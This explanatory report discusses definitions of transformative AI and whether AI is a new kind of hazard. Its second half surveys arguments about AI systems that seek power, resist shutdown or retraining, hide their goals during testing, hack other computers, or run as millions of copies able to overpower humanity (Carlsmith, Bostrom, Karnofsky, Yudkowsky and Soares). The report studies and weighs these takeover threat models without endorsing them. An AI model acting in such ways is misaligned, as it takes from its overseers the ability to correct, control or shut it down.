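# Transformative AI and new technological hazards: what the term means and whether the risk is of a distinct kind

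## What transformative AI means, and what would count as a new hazard

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on the world would be comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Grant-makers, safety researchers and economists use the term to discuss such effects without first settling what kind of machine would cause them or whether it would think as people do. Some of them expect transformative AI to bring dangers unlike those of any earlier technology, while others expect more of the familiar ones, such as fraud, accidents, war and lost jobs. The disagreement is hard to judge because writers on the subject have been rather loose about what "transformative" means and what would make a hazard new.

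### Karnofsky's two definitions

The usual starting point is *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a post by Holden Karnofsky for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. It gave the background to the organisation's plan to make the potential risks of advanced AI a major priority that year. To judge how much a development could matter, Karnofsky asked what the most significant developments in history had been, and whether anything in a given field could match them. For most fields, he thought the answer was no. His examples were the agricultural revolution, which turned hunter-gatherers into settled farmers, and the industrial revolution. Both were driven by new technologies and ideas, which were products of human intelligence. He thought two such upheavals in roughly 10,000 years, one of them within the last 300, were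 enough to make a third conceivable.

His first, rough definition is AI that brings about a transition comparable to or more significant than those two revolutions. Because that leaves so much to judgement, he added a second, more concrete definition, which a system can meet in any of three ways.

One route covers AI systems that could do everything human scientists do, without help, in developing another technology that later gets the credit for a transition on the scale of the two revolutions. A second covers AI that could perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of employing people, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or over half of total world wages. The third covers technology centred on AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, that itself becomes the main driver of such a transition.

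These routes are not all of one type. The route through work is a matter of ability alone. A system would qualify on the day it could do the jobs at the right price, even if no employer ever switched it on. Surveillance and weapons qualify only by what they end up doing to the world, and the scientific route mixes the two, since it combines an ability with a verdict that historians would deliver decades later. Karnofsky acknowledged that neither of his definitions strictly implies the other, though he thought that anything meeting the concrete one would quite likely meet the rough one too. (He put the chance of such AI within 20 years at 10% or more.)

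In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser reported that people who came across the definition usually misunderstood it, imagining far too small a change. He put part of the blame on talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which typically refers to something much more modest. He charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history to show the size of change intended. The change that followed the first industrial revolution was much larger than anything else on the chart, including the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution and the two world wars, and much larger than the second and third industrial revolutions. A technology only as consequential as electricity or the computer would therefore not meet Karnofsky's definition. Muehlhauser relaxed the definition in one way, by counting effects that have not fully arrived by a given date but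 are more or less locked in by then.

### Three levels of transformation

Many people who call AI transformative mean something on the scale of electricity. In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) set out to separate the different senses of "transformative". They compared four earlier definitions and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One, from 2018, included the phrase "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power" without indicating what would count as radical. To resolve the ambiguity, they looked at the history of technology to see along which dimensions large changes differ.

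They found three dimensions, of which only practical irreversibility is common to every case. By the definition they borrow, an irreversible change has long-lasting effects, is impossible or extremely costly to undo, and creates or destroys something that has no equivalent. Nobody can show that a change is irreversible in theory, so they require only that no motivated group could reverse it with the will, knowledge and resources available at the time. Small changes can meet part of this description. The QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878, is very unlikely to change, even though many people think its keys are poorly arranged. The other two dimensions are breadth, which is how many sides of life a change reaches, and extremity, which is how large the change is for its period.

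Combining the dimensions gives three levels, each with a historical counterpart:

- *Narrowly transformative* AI could lead to practically irreversible change in one domain. Nuclear weapons are the model. They altered the calculations of great powers for good and had far less effect on the rest of the economy.
- *Transformative* AI could lead to practically irreversible change broad enough to touch most important aspects of life, with a general rise in productivity as the telltale sign. Here the model is electricity. An attempt to do without it now would very likely cost lives on a catastrophic scale.
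- *Radically transformative* AI meets the same conditions and is also extreme enough to bend the long-run measures of human progress and well-being, as the industrial revolution did.

Electricity is also the standard example of a general-purpose technology. In the definition that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone adopt, such a technology starts with much room for improvement and comes to have wide use, many different uses and many spillovers into other fields. Economic historians put the steam engine and the computer in the same class. Nuclear weapons are not in it, which is why the narrow level is needed. At the other end, Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI scenarios, draws on Ben Garfinkel's idea of a "revolutionary technology", a general-purpose technology that supports an especially fundamental change in how an economy produces things. Garfinkel's main examples are domesticated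 crops and the steam engine.

Writers use "transformative AI" for different levels of change. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the unqualified term for change on the scale of electricity, while Karnofsky's use corresponds to their radical level. Convergence Analysis's definition falls somewhere between. It takes the agricultural and industrial revolutions as loose benchmarks but requires only significant, irreversible changes that reach all of society. Two people can therefore agree that AI will be transformative and have very different futures in mind. From here on, "transformative AI" on its own has Karnofsky's stronger sense.

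Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone make two other points that are relevant to danger. The first is that no single technology clearly caused a change at the radical level; clusters of inventions and social conditions together did. AI may be a partial exception, because it is less a single invention than a method that produces many, including language processing, computer vision and robot learning. The second is that a technology won't necessarily move through the levels in order. Nuclear weapons stayed at the narrow level, and a sudden advance could go straight to the radical level without any warning from the lower ones.

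### The economists' number

Economists have tried to define transformative AI by a figure instead of a historical comparison. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) name nine large problems for economists, from growth and income distribution to safety risks. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they define transformative AI as AI that raises total factor productivity growth to at least three to five times its historical average. Such growth might come from radically new goods and production processes, or from a change in which inputs are scarce.

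Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. Brookings' *Machines of mind* describes it as a measure of the impact of technology. A common way to compute it begins with an equation for the whole economy:

Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a)

Here Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, software), L is hours of labour, a is capital's share of income and A is total factor productivity. In terms of growth rates, this becomes approximately:

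growth of A = growth of Y − a × growth of K − (1−a) × growth of L

Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and hours worked by 1%, and capital's share is one third. More capital accounts for 1 point of the growth and more labour for about 0.67. The remaining 1.33 points are growth in total factor productivity, which means people got more out of the same inputs. Because this figure is a remainder, it also includes every error in measuring the other terms.

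Productivity growth at three to five times the historical average has large effects because growth compounds. If the historical average is about 1% a year, productivity doubles in about 70 years at that rate, in about 23 years at 3%, and in about 14 years at 5%. Over half a century, productivity multiplies by 1.6 at 1%, by 4.4 at 3%, and by more than 11 at 5%. At 5%, it would grow more within one working life than it would in two centuries at 1%.

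Duration therefore matters as much as the rate. Four years at 3% would leave productivity only about 8% higher than four years at 1%, which would be a good boom but nothing like an industrial revolution. The baseline matters too, and "historical average" does not specify a period. Labour productivity, or output per hour, is a different statistic from total factor productivity, but it shows how much the choice of period can change the threshold. ITIF, a technology-policy institute in Washington, puts US labour productivity growth at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since in *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine* (2025). Three times the average is 6.9% for the earlier period and 4.8% for the later one.

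Forecasters also use "transformative" for shorter and smaller changes. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, from the AI developer Anthropic, includes an "extreme change" scenario in which gross domestic product is 32% higher by 2030. That is well above mainstream estimates of AI's effect, some of which are near 1.5 percentage points of labour-productivity growth a year. But growth of 1% a year would produce the same 32% gain in 28 years. Whether the change in this scenario is comparable to the industrial revolution depends on what happens after 2030.

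A productivity threshold can miss serious hazards. If a government used AI to make dissent permanently impossible, the change could be irreversible and as deep as any in history, but it might have little effect on productivity. Karnofsky's definition would include that case because it also covers AI that transforms society through surveillance and weapons.

### Abilities and effects

Two older terms, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, describe what a machine can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could perform roughly any intellectual task a human can. Superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's word for an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. *Transformative AI*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI-safety researchers, contrasts these terms with transformative AI, which refers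 to effects on humanity through the economy, state power and international security.

Researchers at Google DeepMind sort AI systems into six levels, from "no AI" to "superhuman". According to Convergence Analysis, a "competent" system in this scheme outperforms at least half of skilled adults. That is well below superintelligence, but the DeepMind team reportedly thought a competent AGI might bring rapid social change.

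Karnofsky meant "transformative AI" to be mostly less restrictive than "AGI" or "superintelligence". He expected that any AGI or superintelligence would probably also be transformative, but he wanted to include systems that are brilliant in a few fields and useless in others. Convergence Analysis gives three examples of transformation without AGI: a totalitarian state uses AI to defeat its rivals and then holds power indefinitely, someone uses AI to design and release a virus that kills nearly everyone, and narrow AI makes energy cheap and abundant. The term applies whether or not the transition is welcome.

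A hypothetical case shows how much the definitions can differ. Suppose an AI system can only design chemical catalysts. Human chemists test its designs, and human engineers build the plants. One of its catalysts makes fuel from air and sunlight at a small fraction of the price of oil, and over the next 40 years cheap energy reaches every country and remakes industry, farming and the balance of power. Assume that historians later rank this with the industrial revolution, and that it doubles productivity on top of the 1% annual growth that would have happened anyway.

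| Definition | Does the catalyst designer qualify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AGI or superintelligence | No | It has one skill |
| Karnofsky, rough definition | Yes | The transition matches the industrial revolution |
| Karnofsky, concrete definition | No | Humans do much of the science, the system cannot do most jobs, and a catalyst is not an AI-centred technology |
| Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, middle level | Yes | The change is broad and practically irreversible |
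| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | No, narrowly | Productivity growth rises to about 2.8%, short of three times 1% |

The last row comes from spreading one extra doubling over 40 years, which adds about 1.75 percentage points to annual growth. If the same change had taken 30 years, growth would have been about 3.4% and the system would have qualified. A slower building programme or a long dispute over permits can therefore determine whether the same system qualifies.

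The economists' own work shows the same gap between what a machine can do and what follows from it. In September 2025 Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal held a conference at Stanford on transformative AI. According to *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, they told participants to assume a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. It means millions of systems that match or surpass the world's brightest minds in virtually every cognitive domain, each working 10 to 100 times faster than a person. This assumption describes the systems' abilities and leaves open whether they would triple productivity growth. A conference paper by Ben Jones argues that physical experiments, regulatory approval and human adoption would hold back innovation even if intelligence were unlimited.

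### The cost of waiting for effects

Defining transformative AI by its effects keeps attention on what people care about and avoids arguments about machine minds, but nobody can confirm a case until the effects have appeared. Economists generally expect the gains from a general-purpose technology to appear only after much of the early improvement is done and many complementary inventions exist. An observer in the early years of electricity could have guessed that it was important but could not have measured how important. Agrawal and colleagues summarise work by Coyle and Poquiz showing that gross domestic product misses free digital goods and improvements in personalised services, so even a large effect may show up in the statistics late or only in part.

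Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define each of their levels as AI with the *potential* to lead to such change. This allows someone to apply the label early, but the label then depends on a forecast, so people with different forecasts will apply it differently. Convergence Analysis instead distinguishes the date when someone develops transformative AI from the date when it transforms society. The interval may be long if firms have to adopt the technology piece by piece, or short if the AI takes the form of agents, meaning systems that pursue goals over many steps with little human direction.

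The delay is a serious defect for anyone who hopes to prevent harm. A government cannot sensibly wait for proof that an AI system has changed civilisation before deciding whether to inspect it, which is one reason laws and company policies rely on measured capabilities. The delay also means that the word "transformative" cannot by itself warn of danger. The vocabulary that disaster planners already use is better suited to that purpose.

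### Hazard and risk

The entry *Hazard* in the standard terminology of the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) covers any "process, phenomenon or human activity" that may kill or injure people, damage property, disrupt society and the economy, or degrade the environment. This definition is broad enough to include the operation of an AI system. An annotation excludes armed conflict, which other bodies of law govern.

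Risk is different from hazard. UNDRR's *Disaster risk* defines risk as the potential loss over a given period, as a function of hazard, exposure, vulnerability and capacity. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* describes exposure as the people, buildings and other assets in the hazard's way. A river that floods an empty plain is therefore a hazard but poses little risk. Vulnerability means the conditions that make people and assets more susceptible to the hazard's effects, and capacity is what a community can draw on to cope.

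Malicious software works the same way, with the malware as the hazard. A hospital that keeps its records on a connected network is exposed to it, old unpatched machines make the hospital vulnerable, and a rehearsed plan for working on paper adds to its capacity. AI could raise the risk by writing better malware, leading the hospital to put more of its work on the network, or leaving staff out of practice with paper. In each case patients would be in more danger, but there would be no new hazard. Much of the argument over AI is about whether it only raises the risk from existing hazards in these ways or also creates new ones.

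UNDRR and the International Science Council, a federation of scientific bodies, also publish a list of the world's recognised hazards, the Hazard Information Profiles. The preliminary edition, *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles* (2025), lists 282 hazards, from tsunamis to snakebite, and the final count in UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) is 281. The preliminary list has no entry for AI. Its technological section has seven cyber hazards: malware, data breaches, advanced persistent threats (intruders who stay hidden in a network for a long time), denial of service, supply chain attacks, cyberbullying and social engineering. Nuclear agents, nuclear plant failure and power outages also have entries. The report mentions machine learning as a way to make the profiles easier for software to read.

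AI's absence from the list is weaker evidence than it looks, because of the criteria the compilers used. A hazard had to be able to affect a community, have a measurable extent in space and time, and have both preventive and reactive measures available against it. The compilers left out complex human activities that they could not reduce to a limited set of hazards, as well as underlying drivers of risk. Climate change is missing because it counts as a driver, even though it is dangerous. AI may be missing for the same reason, as something that makes listed hazards worse. The requirement for countermeasures would also exclude any danger that had no available defence, however grave it was. UNDRR and the International Science Council recommend that future reviews search for emerging hazards, and they have changed the numbering so that new ones can be added.

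### Three tests for a distinct category

Neither the UN terminology nor the definitions of transformative AI above give a rule for telling a new kind of hazard from a bigger version of an old one. This report therefore uses the three tests below, which are its own and have no official standing. Another writer could reasonably draw the lines elsewhere. A hazard belongs to a distinct category of risk if it passes at least one of the tests.

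- *New pathway.* The hazard leads to harm by a chain of events that had no counterpart before.
- *Scale or speed.* The harm is so large or so fast that the institutions responsible for dealing with it (hospitals, courts, insurers, armies, regulators) cannot absorb it.
- *Failed defences.* Protections that worked against known hazards stop working against this one.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious test case if war counts, as it does here despite the UN annotation. (The profiles are not strict about this either, since they list international armed conflict.) On the pathway test, a nuclear explosion differs from ordinary explosives because it produces radiation and fallout, which can sicken people far downwind of the target days later. On scale and speed, one weapon can destroy a city centre within seconds, including the hospitals and fire stations needed for the emergency response. Missiles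 can cross an ocean in about half an hour, which leaves a government minutes to decide what to do.

Nuclear weapons defeated the strategy behind air defence without making the guns and fighters any less effective. Air defence against conventional bombing worked by attrition. Bombers had to return many times to do decisive damage, so shooting down a modest share of them on each raid could be enough. If defenders shot down a tenth of the bombers on every raid, about a third of the original force would remain after ten raids, and few air forces could sustain such losses. But suppose 100 bombers come once, each carrying a nuclear weapon for a different city. A defence that stops 90 of them has nine times the earlier interception rate, and ten cities are still destroyed.

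Electricity is harder to place. Before power lines, lightning was almost the only electric current that could kill people, and blackouts, which have their own entry in the profiles, could not be a hazard until people depended on the grid. Electricity therefore passes the pathway test if the test is read literally, but so does almost every invention, from the ladder to the microwave oven. The test is useful only if the pathway is described in fairly general terms. Electrocution then has lightning as a forerunner, fires from bad wiring resemble fires from lamps and stoves, and a blackout resembles the failure of a town's water supply. How general the description should be is a matter of judgement that can decide the case, so the pathway test depends more on judgement than the other two tests.

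The other two tests are less troublesome. Electrification spread over decades, town by town, and fuses, insulation, wiring codes and inspectors spread with it. Accidents mostly affected one house or factory at a time and were small enough for fire brigades and insurers to manage. Existing protections such as firebreaks and fire engines still worked much as before, although crews had to learn to cut the current first. The strongest case against this verdict is the modern grid, since a long failure across a continent might well overwhelm the institutions that would have to respond. But that danger grew over a century, and came less from the current itself than from people's increasing dependence on the things they connected to it.

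Electricity had broader effects than the bomb but is a weaker example of a new hazard. It changed almost every part of daily life, yet its dangers fit fairly well among those that people already knew how to handle. The bomb passes all three tests, although it changed little of daily life. Convincing evidence that AI will be transformative would therefore not show that its hazards are of a new kind, and an AI system with quite narrow uses might present a new kind of hazard long before anyone could call AI transformative.

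## The view that AI is a new hazard because it can pursue goals of its own

Some AI researchers and philosophers expect advanced AI to bring a danger unlike those from nuclear reactors or computer viruses. They worry about a machine that plans well, has the wrong goal, and plans around the people who try to correct it. Radioactive dust from a reactor meltdown can drift for hundreds of miles, but it does nothing to thwart the crews who clean it up. When a thief uses a computer virus, the thief is the one working against the defenders.

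*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the case at length. Carlsmith wrote it while working at Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker for which Karnofsky had defined transformative AI. He drew the contrast with nuclear contamination. Pathogens and computer viruses are a closer comparison because they copy themselves, but they cannot reason about the people who fight them, as an AI agent with a bad goal could. Carlsmith compares such an agent to an employee who steals from the company, and an ordinary malfunction to an employee who gives a bad presentation.

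Most bad goals would not lead to anything so serious. Suppose an AI system runs an electricity grid and, because of a flaw in its objectives, supplies only one of two towns during certain storms. The other town may suffer badly, but engineers can fix the system. The danger is much greater if the system hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists when the engineers try to disconnect it. Carlsmith calls such behavior misaligned power-seeking, where power means roughly whatever helps many agents reach many goals.

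### Three capabilities

The argument applies to systems with three properties, and it fails if any of them is missing.

*Advanced capability* means outperforming the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power today, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, political strategy or persuasion. A system without it might seek power, but people could easily stop it. A system can have advanced capability without matching humans at everything, so the argument does not depend on AGI.

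Carlsmith defines *agentic planning* as making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, with the help of a model of the world. A system that doesn't choose actions for their consequences has no reason to seek power as a step towards something else. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, meets the definition. Thermostats and forest fires don't, and neither does a language model that writes a business plan on request, unless it writes the plan to further an objective of its own.

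*Strategic awareness* concerns how much of the world a planner's model covers. DeepMind's AlphaGo planned superbly, but its model covered only the Go board. A strategically aware planner could work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from switching it off. A planner without that knowledge might do damage, but it would not recognise that people could prevent it from achieving its goal by switching it off.

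Carlsmith does not claim that these properties are enough to make a system dangerous. He says he has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient.

### Why almost any goal could lead to power-seeking

Proponents of this view have to explain why a system would seek power even if its designers never asked it to. Bostrom (2012) gave a two-part explanation in *The Superintelligent Will*. The first part is the "orthogonality thesis", which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake, and intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A brilliant machine could therefore have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal.

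One reply is that a sufficiently intelligent mind would grasp moral truths and be moved by them. Bostrom answers that even if such truths exist, understanding them might take some faculty other than skill at planning, and a machine could lack that faculty and still be very powerful. His thesis is only about which minds are possible, and he notes that it doesn't show how hard it would be to build a machine with a particular goal.

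Bostrom's second thesis, "instrumental convergence", is that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones. Applied to the pi machine, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. The machine chooses actions according to how many decimals it expects them to produce, now and later.
2. It will produce more if it keeps running, keeps its present goal, reasons better, has better technology and controls more resources.
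3. Those five conditions would also help a machine that counted sand grains or made paperclips, and indeed one with almost any long-range goal.
4. A machine with a good enough model of the world will recognise this.
5. It will therefore try to bring those conditions about, unless the cost is too high or something else in its goals weighs against it.

According to Carlsmith, Bostrom gave the same five in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, following earlier work by Stephen Omohundro. The first two bring the machine into conflict with people, because developers who find a fault in a system will want to switch it off or retrain it, and either would lead to fewer decimals. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead," so the machine can resist the developers without fearing death.

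Bostrom describes many exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need more intelligence, and he mentions the sea squirt, whose larva digests part of its own brain once it settles on a rock. Gathering resources may not be worthwhile if an agent lacks the technology to use them or has strong rivals. But a modest goal may not stop an agent from gathering resources. A machine built to make exactly 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that there really are 32, if it had no better use for them.

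The theory also implies that good behaviour can be conditional. The pi machine would cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced the most decimals. Bostrom argues that if it came to expect more decimals from destroying humanity, its behaviour would change at once.

Carlsmith's experimental evidence for convergence is slight. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek with movable blocks and ramps, and rewarded them only for seeing or staying unseen. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers learned to climb over with ramps, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could reach them. So the agents took control of resources without being directly rewarded for it. But OpenAI did not train them to avoid this, as a developer worried about power-seeking would.

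Training of that kind might work. Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim that could turn out false, and he can imagine systems that never consider plans for gaining power. But such a system would have to pursue a bad goal, understand that power would help, and consistently ignore that fact, which he calls "a delicate dance".

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith built these ideas into an argument that an existential catastrophe will happen by 2070. He uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. He gives each premise a probability, assuming the earlier premises are true.

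| Premise | Carlsmith's estimate in 2021 | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building systems with all three properties becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power, causing over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% | 13.5% |
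| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The figure for the third premise is fairly low because he expects ordinary testing to reveal many problems, and public anger, regulation and liability to deter companies from deploying a system whose safety is in doubt. But a system might hide its goals during testing, or a company might be overconfident or afraid of losing to a rival. The figure for the fifth is low because $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, falls far short of the end of human control.

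Because the result is a product, it changes in proportion to each estimate. If the third premise is 80% likely instead of 40%, the total doubles to about 10%, and if it is 20% likely, the total halves to 2.6%. Someone who now regards the first premise as certain gets 7.9%. Changing a single estimate can bring the total close to zero but cannot raise it above about 13%, the result if either the third or the fifth premise is certain. Carlsmith's result ranged from about 1% when he used low estimates throughout to about 40% when he used high ones. He reports that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

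In May 2022 he added a note that put the total at more than 10%, but he did not revise the six individual figures. If he had changed only the probability of the third premise, or only that of the fifth, he would have had to raise it from 40% to at least 78% to reach the new total.

Others have used the same structure. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) assesses claims that closely match Carlsmith's premises. Rohin Shah reported in the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of safety research, that his own numbers came to 3%, later adjusted to about 4%. They differed from Carlsmith's mainly because Shah was more optimistic about remedies. Nate Soares expected dangerous systems much sooner than Carlsmith did.

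Soares and others also objected to the multiplication itself. People hesitate to call any step nearly certain, so an argument with more steps tends to produce a lower number. Six steps at 90% each give 53%, and twelve give 28%, even if the extra steps only add detail. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum post where Carlsmith shared his work, suspected that this "multiple-stage fallacy" explained much of the disagreement. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* criticized Carlsmith for asking what must go wrong for catastrophe to occur, when he could have asked what must go right for the world to reach lasting safety.

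Carlsmith accepts that catastrophe could happen even if some premises were false, so his total is a lower bound on the danger from power-seeking AI. But he points out that an argument with few steps can hide how much it assumes. He tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This only weakly confirms his first estimate, since by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. He also admits to a bias that probably raises his estimate, because most of the people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it.

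### Whether AI could win

Carlsmith's fifth premise requires AI systems both to seek power and to be able to overpower humanity. Bostrom had imagined a superintelligence that could out-plan everyone and invent new weapons. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, Karnofsky argued that systems no more capable than people might be able to overpower humanity because there could be so many of them.

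Karnofsky's argument relies on the fact that training an AI system takes far more computing than running it. If training takes as much computing as one copy would use in 300 million years, the same computing can run 300 million copies for a year. Karnofsky assumed that the first system able to do the work of a remote human employee would arrive around 2036. From a colleague's estimates of the computing required, he concluded that its developer could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more hardware and find ways to run more copies on it.

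Karnofsky asks readers to imagine that hundreds of millions of skilled people on another planet were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet. They would still be dangerous without bodies on Earth, because they could recruit human allies and operate robots remotely. He expects some warning signs, but notes that people in revolutions can quickly go from peace to fighting once they see a chance of success.

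Amodei gives newer numbers in *The Adolescence of Technology*, in line with his "country of geniuses". He expects the resources used to train a powerful model to be enough to run millions of copies of it, on computing clusters of the size projected for about 2027. Five million copies working at 20 times human speed would match 100 million people if speed translated directly into work, but Amodei cautions that the physical world or slow software may slow them down.

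These numbers matter only if the copies act together, and a hundred million copies working for different customers would need some reason to do so. Karnofsky assumes that they act together and postpones the question of why. Copies of one system would share any flaw in its goals, which makes them more likely to have a common aim than unrelated agents would be. But the flaw might just as well lead each copy to pursue its own task at the expense of the others.

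### Yudkowsky and Soares

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a much stronger claim in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their central prediction, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that humans will lose control of AI by default. They conclude, in a passage quoted in a Lawfare review, that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current methods and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

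One reason they give is that AI systems are "grown, not crafted". Engineers set up billions of numbers and a training process adjusts them, so nobody writes the system's goals line by line. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares compared this process to human evolution. A taste for sugar and fat once led people to eat well, but after they invented fast food, the same taste led them to eat badly. An AI system might likewise acquire goals that produce helpful behaviour only while its options are limited. Developers may also get no second attempt. In his review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler explains the book's comparison with space probes, which engineers can test only in conditions that approximate those the probes will meet.

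This claim is much stronger than Carlsmith's. In 2021, the probabilities he gave his last four premises multiplied to about 10%, his estimate of the chance of catastrophe once the systems are feasible and there are strong incentives to build them. To reach 95%, those four probabilities would have to average almost 99%. The book is about superintelligence, which is a higher bar than Carlsmith's three properties, and this explains some of the gap. Much of the rest comes from disagreement about whether people will see smaller failures first and learn from them, as Carlsmith expects.

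The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, by a writer who agrees with about half of the book, argues that the book proves less than it claims and relies on two unstated premises. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* separates the claims that AI will become superhuman, that it will gain great power over the physical world, and that nobody knows how to make it use that power well. A reader can accept the first and third claims and still doubt the second. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, from Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs and so has an interest in the outcome, argues that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence.

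The complaint is a fair criticism of the book's certainty. The junk-food analogy shows that a process can produce goals that later differ from what it selected for, but not how often this happens or how large the difference will be. AI developers are also trying to prevent the problem, and evolution involved no such effort.

### Services instead of agents

K. Eric Drexler described a future without such agents in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each with a bounded task such as translating documents, designing machine parts or checking the designs. Together, the services could do what people hope a superintelligence would do, but none would have a long-range goal to protect.

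This possibility accounts for much of the 20% chance Carlsmith gives to his second premise being false, and he says he would be substantially comforted to learn that agents were not uniquely useful. He doubts it mainly because so many of the jobs people want done seem to require planning. Training a general planner may also be the most efficient way to get a system that learns new tasks quickly. And a set of services might plan as a whole even if no single service does. People could perform some of the steps themselves as a check, but Carlsmith expects pressure to remove people as they become the slowest part. Drexler disputes how strong that pressure would be.

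Developers' current aims support Carlsmith's side of the argument. Amodei describes an AI that can complete tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself, as a capable employee would. Still, a system that finishes a week's work and stops is in some ways more like one of Drexler's services than like the pi machine. It meets Carlsmith's definition of a planner, but it has less reason to protect itself after the job is done.

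### Whether machines have goals

Another objection is that talk of goals is anthropomorphic, meaning that it attributes human motives to a program. Bostrom agrees that people often make this mistake, as when they say that a car didn't want to start. He thinks correcting it should make them more worried about AI, because the human motives they wrongly expect include kindness and restraint. His argument also doesn't require an AI to have anything like an urge. Omohundro had written of "drives" in AI systems, but Bostrom avoids the word. He notes that people have no drive to file tax returns, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals.

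A related objection is that humans seek power because evolution favoured it, and AI systems have a different history. Carlsmith replies that the argument rests on power being useful to an agent whatever its history, not on AI resembling humans. The psychologist Steven Pinker has observed that women are a highly advanced intelligence that evolved without the urge to conquer. Carlsmith answers that how much power people seek depends on what they must do or give up to get it. For example, few people try to build a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars.

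Carlsmith also sets aside whether a machine "really" has goals. For his purposes, it is enough that describing the machine as having goals predicts what it will do. This works well for a chess program, which will predictably defend its king, but less well for a system whose apparent objective changes with the situation. Carlsmith names this as one of the likeliest ways for his argument to mislead, since a writer could use a loose sense of "planning" to show that AI systems plan and a strict sense to predict that they will seek power. The charge of anthropomorphism therefore leaves open the empirical question of whether a system pursues the same objective when it has a real opportunity to gain power as it does otherwise.

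### Probability estimates in 2026

In September 2026, estimates of this danger reached a mass audience. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, backed him. Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". In Manx Radio's *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, he calls the risk from present models low and says he is worried about a superintelligence that AI might help to build.

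Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10–20%. Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites an estimate of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. But Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, considers such a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

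These estimates are of different outcomes, so an average of them would mean very little. Hubinger's is about extinction within ten years. Amodei's could include disasters that leave most people alive. Carlsmith's covers permanent loss of human power by 2070, and only through misaligned power-seeking. The popular term "p(doom)" can also include disasters caused by people who use AI to make biological weapons.

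The technology newsletter Big Technology goes further and calls the risk "completely unquantifiable", arguing that a percentage makes guesswork look like mathematics. Hinton largely agrees, telling CNN that anyone who gives such a number is "really just making a wild guess". There are no past cases of superintelligence from which to estimate the risk, the way an insurer estimates the chance of a house fire from records of millions of houses.

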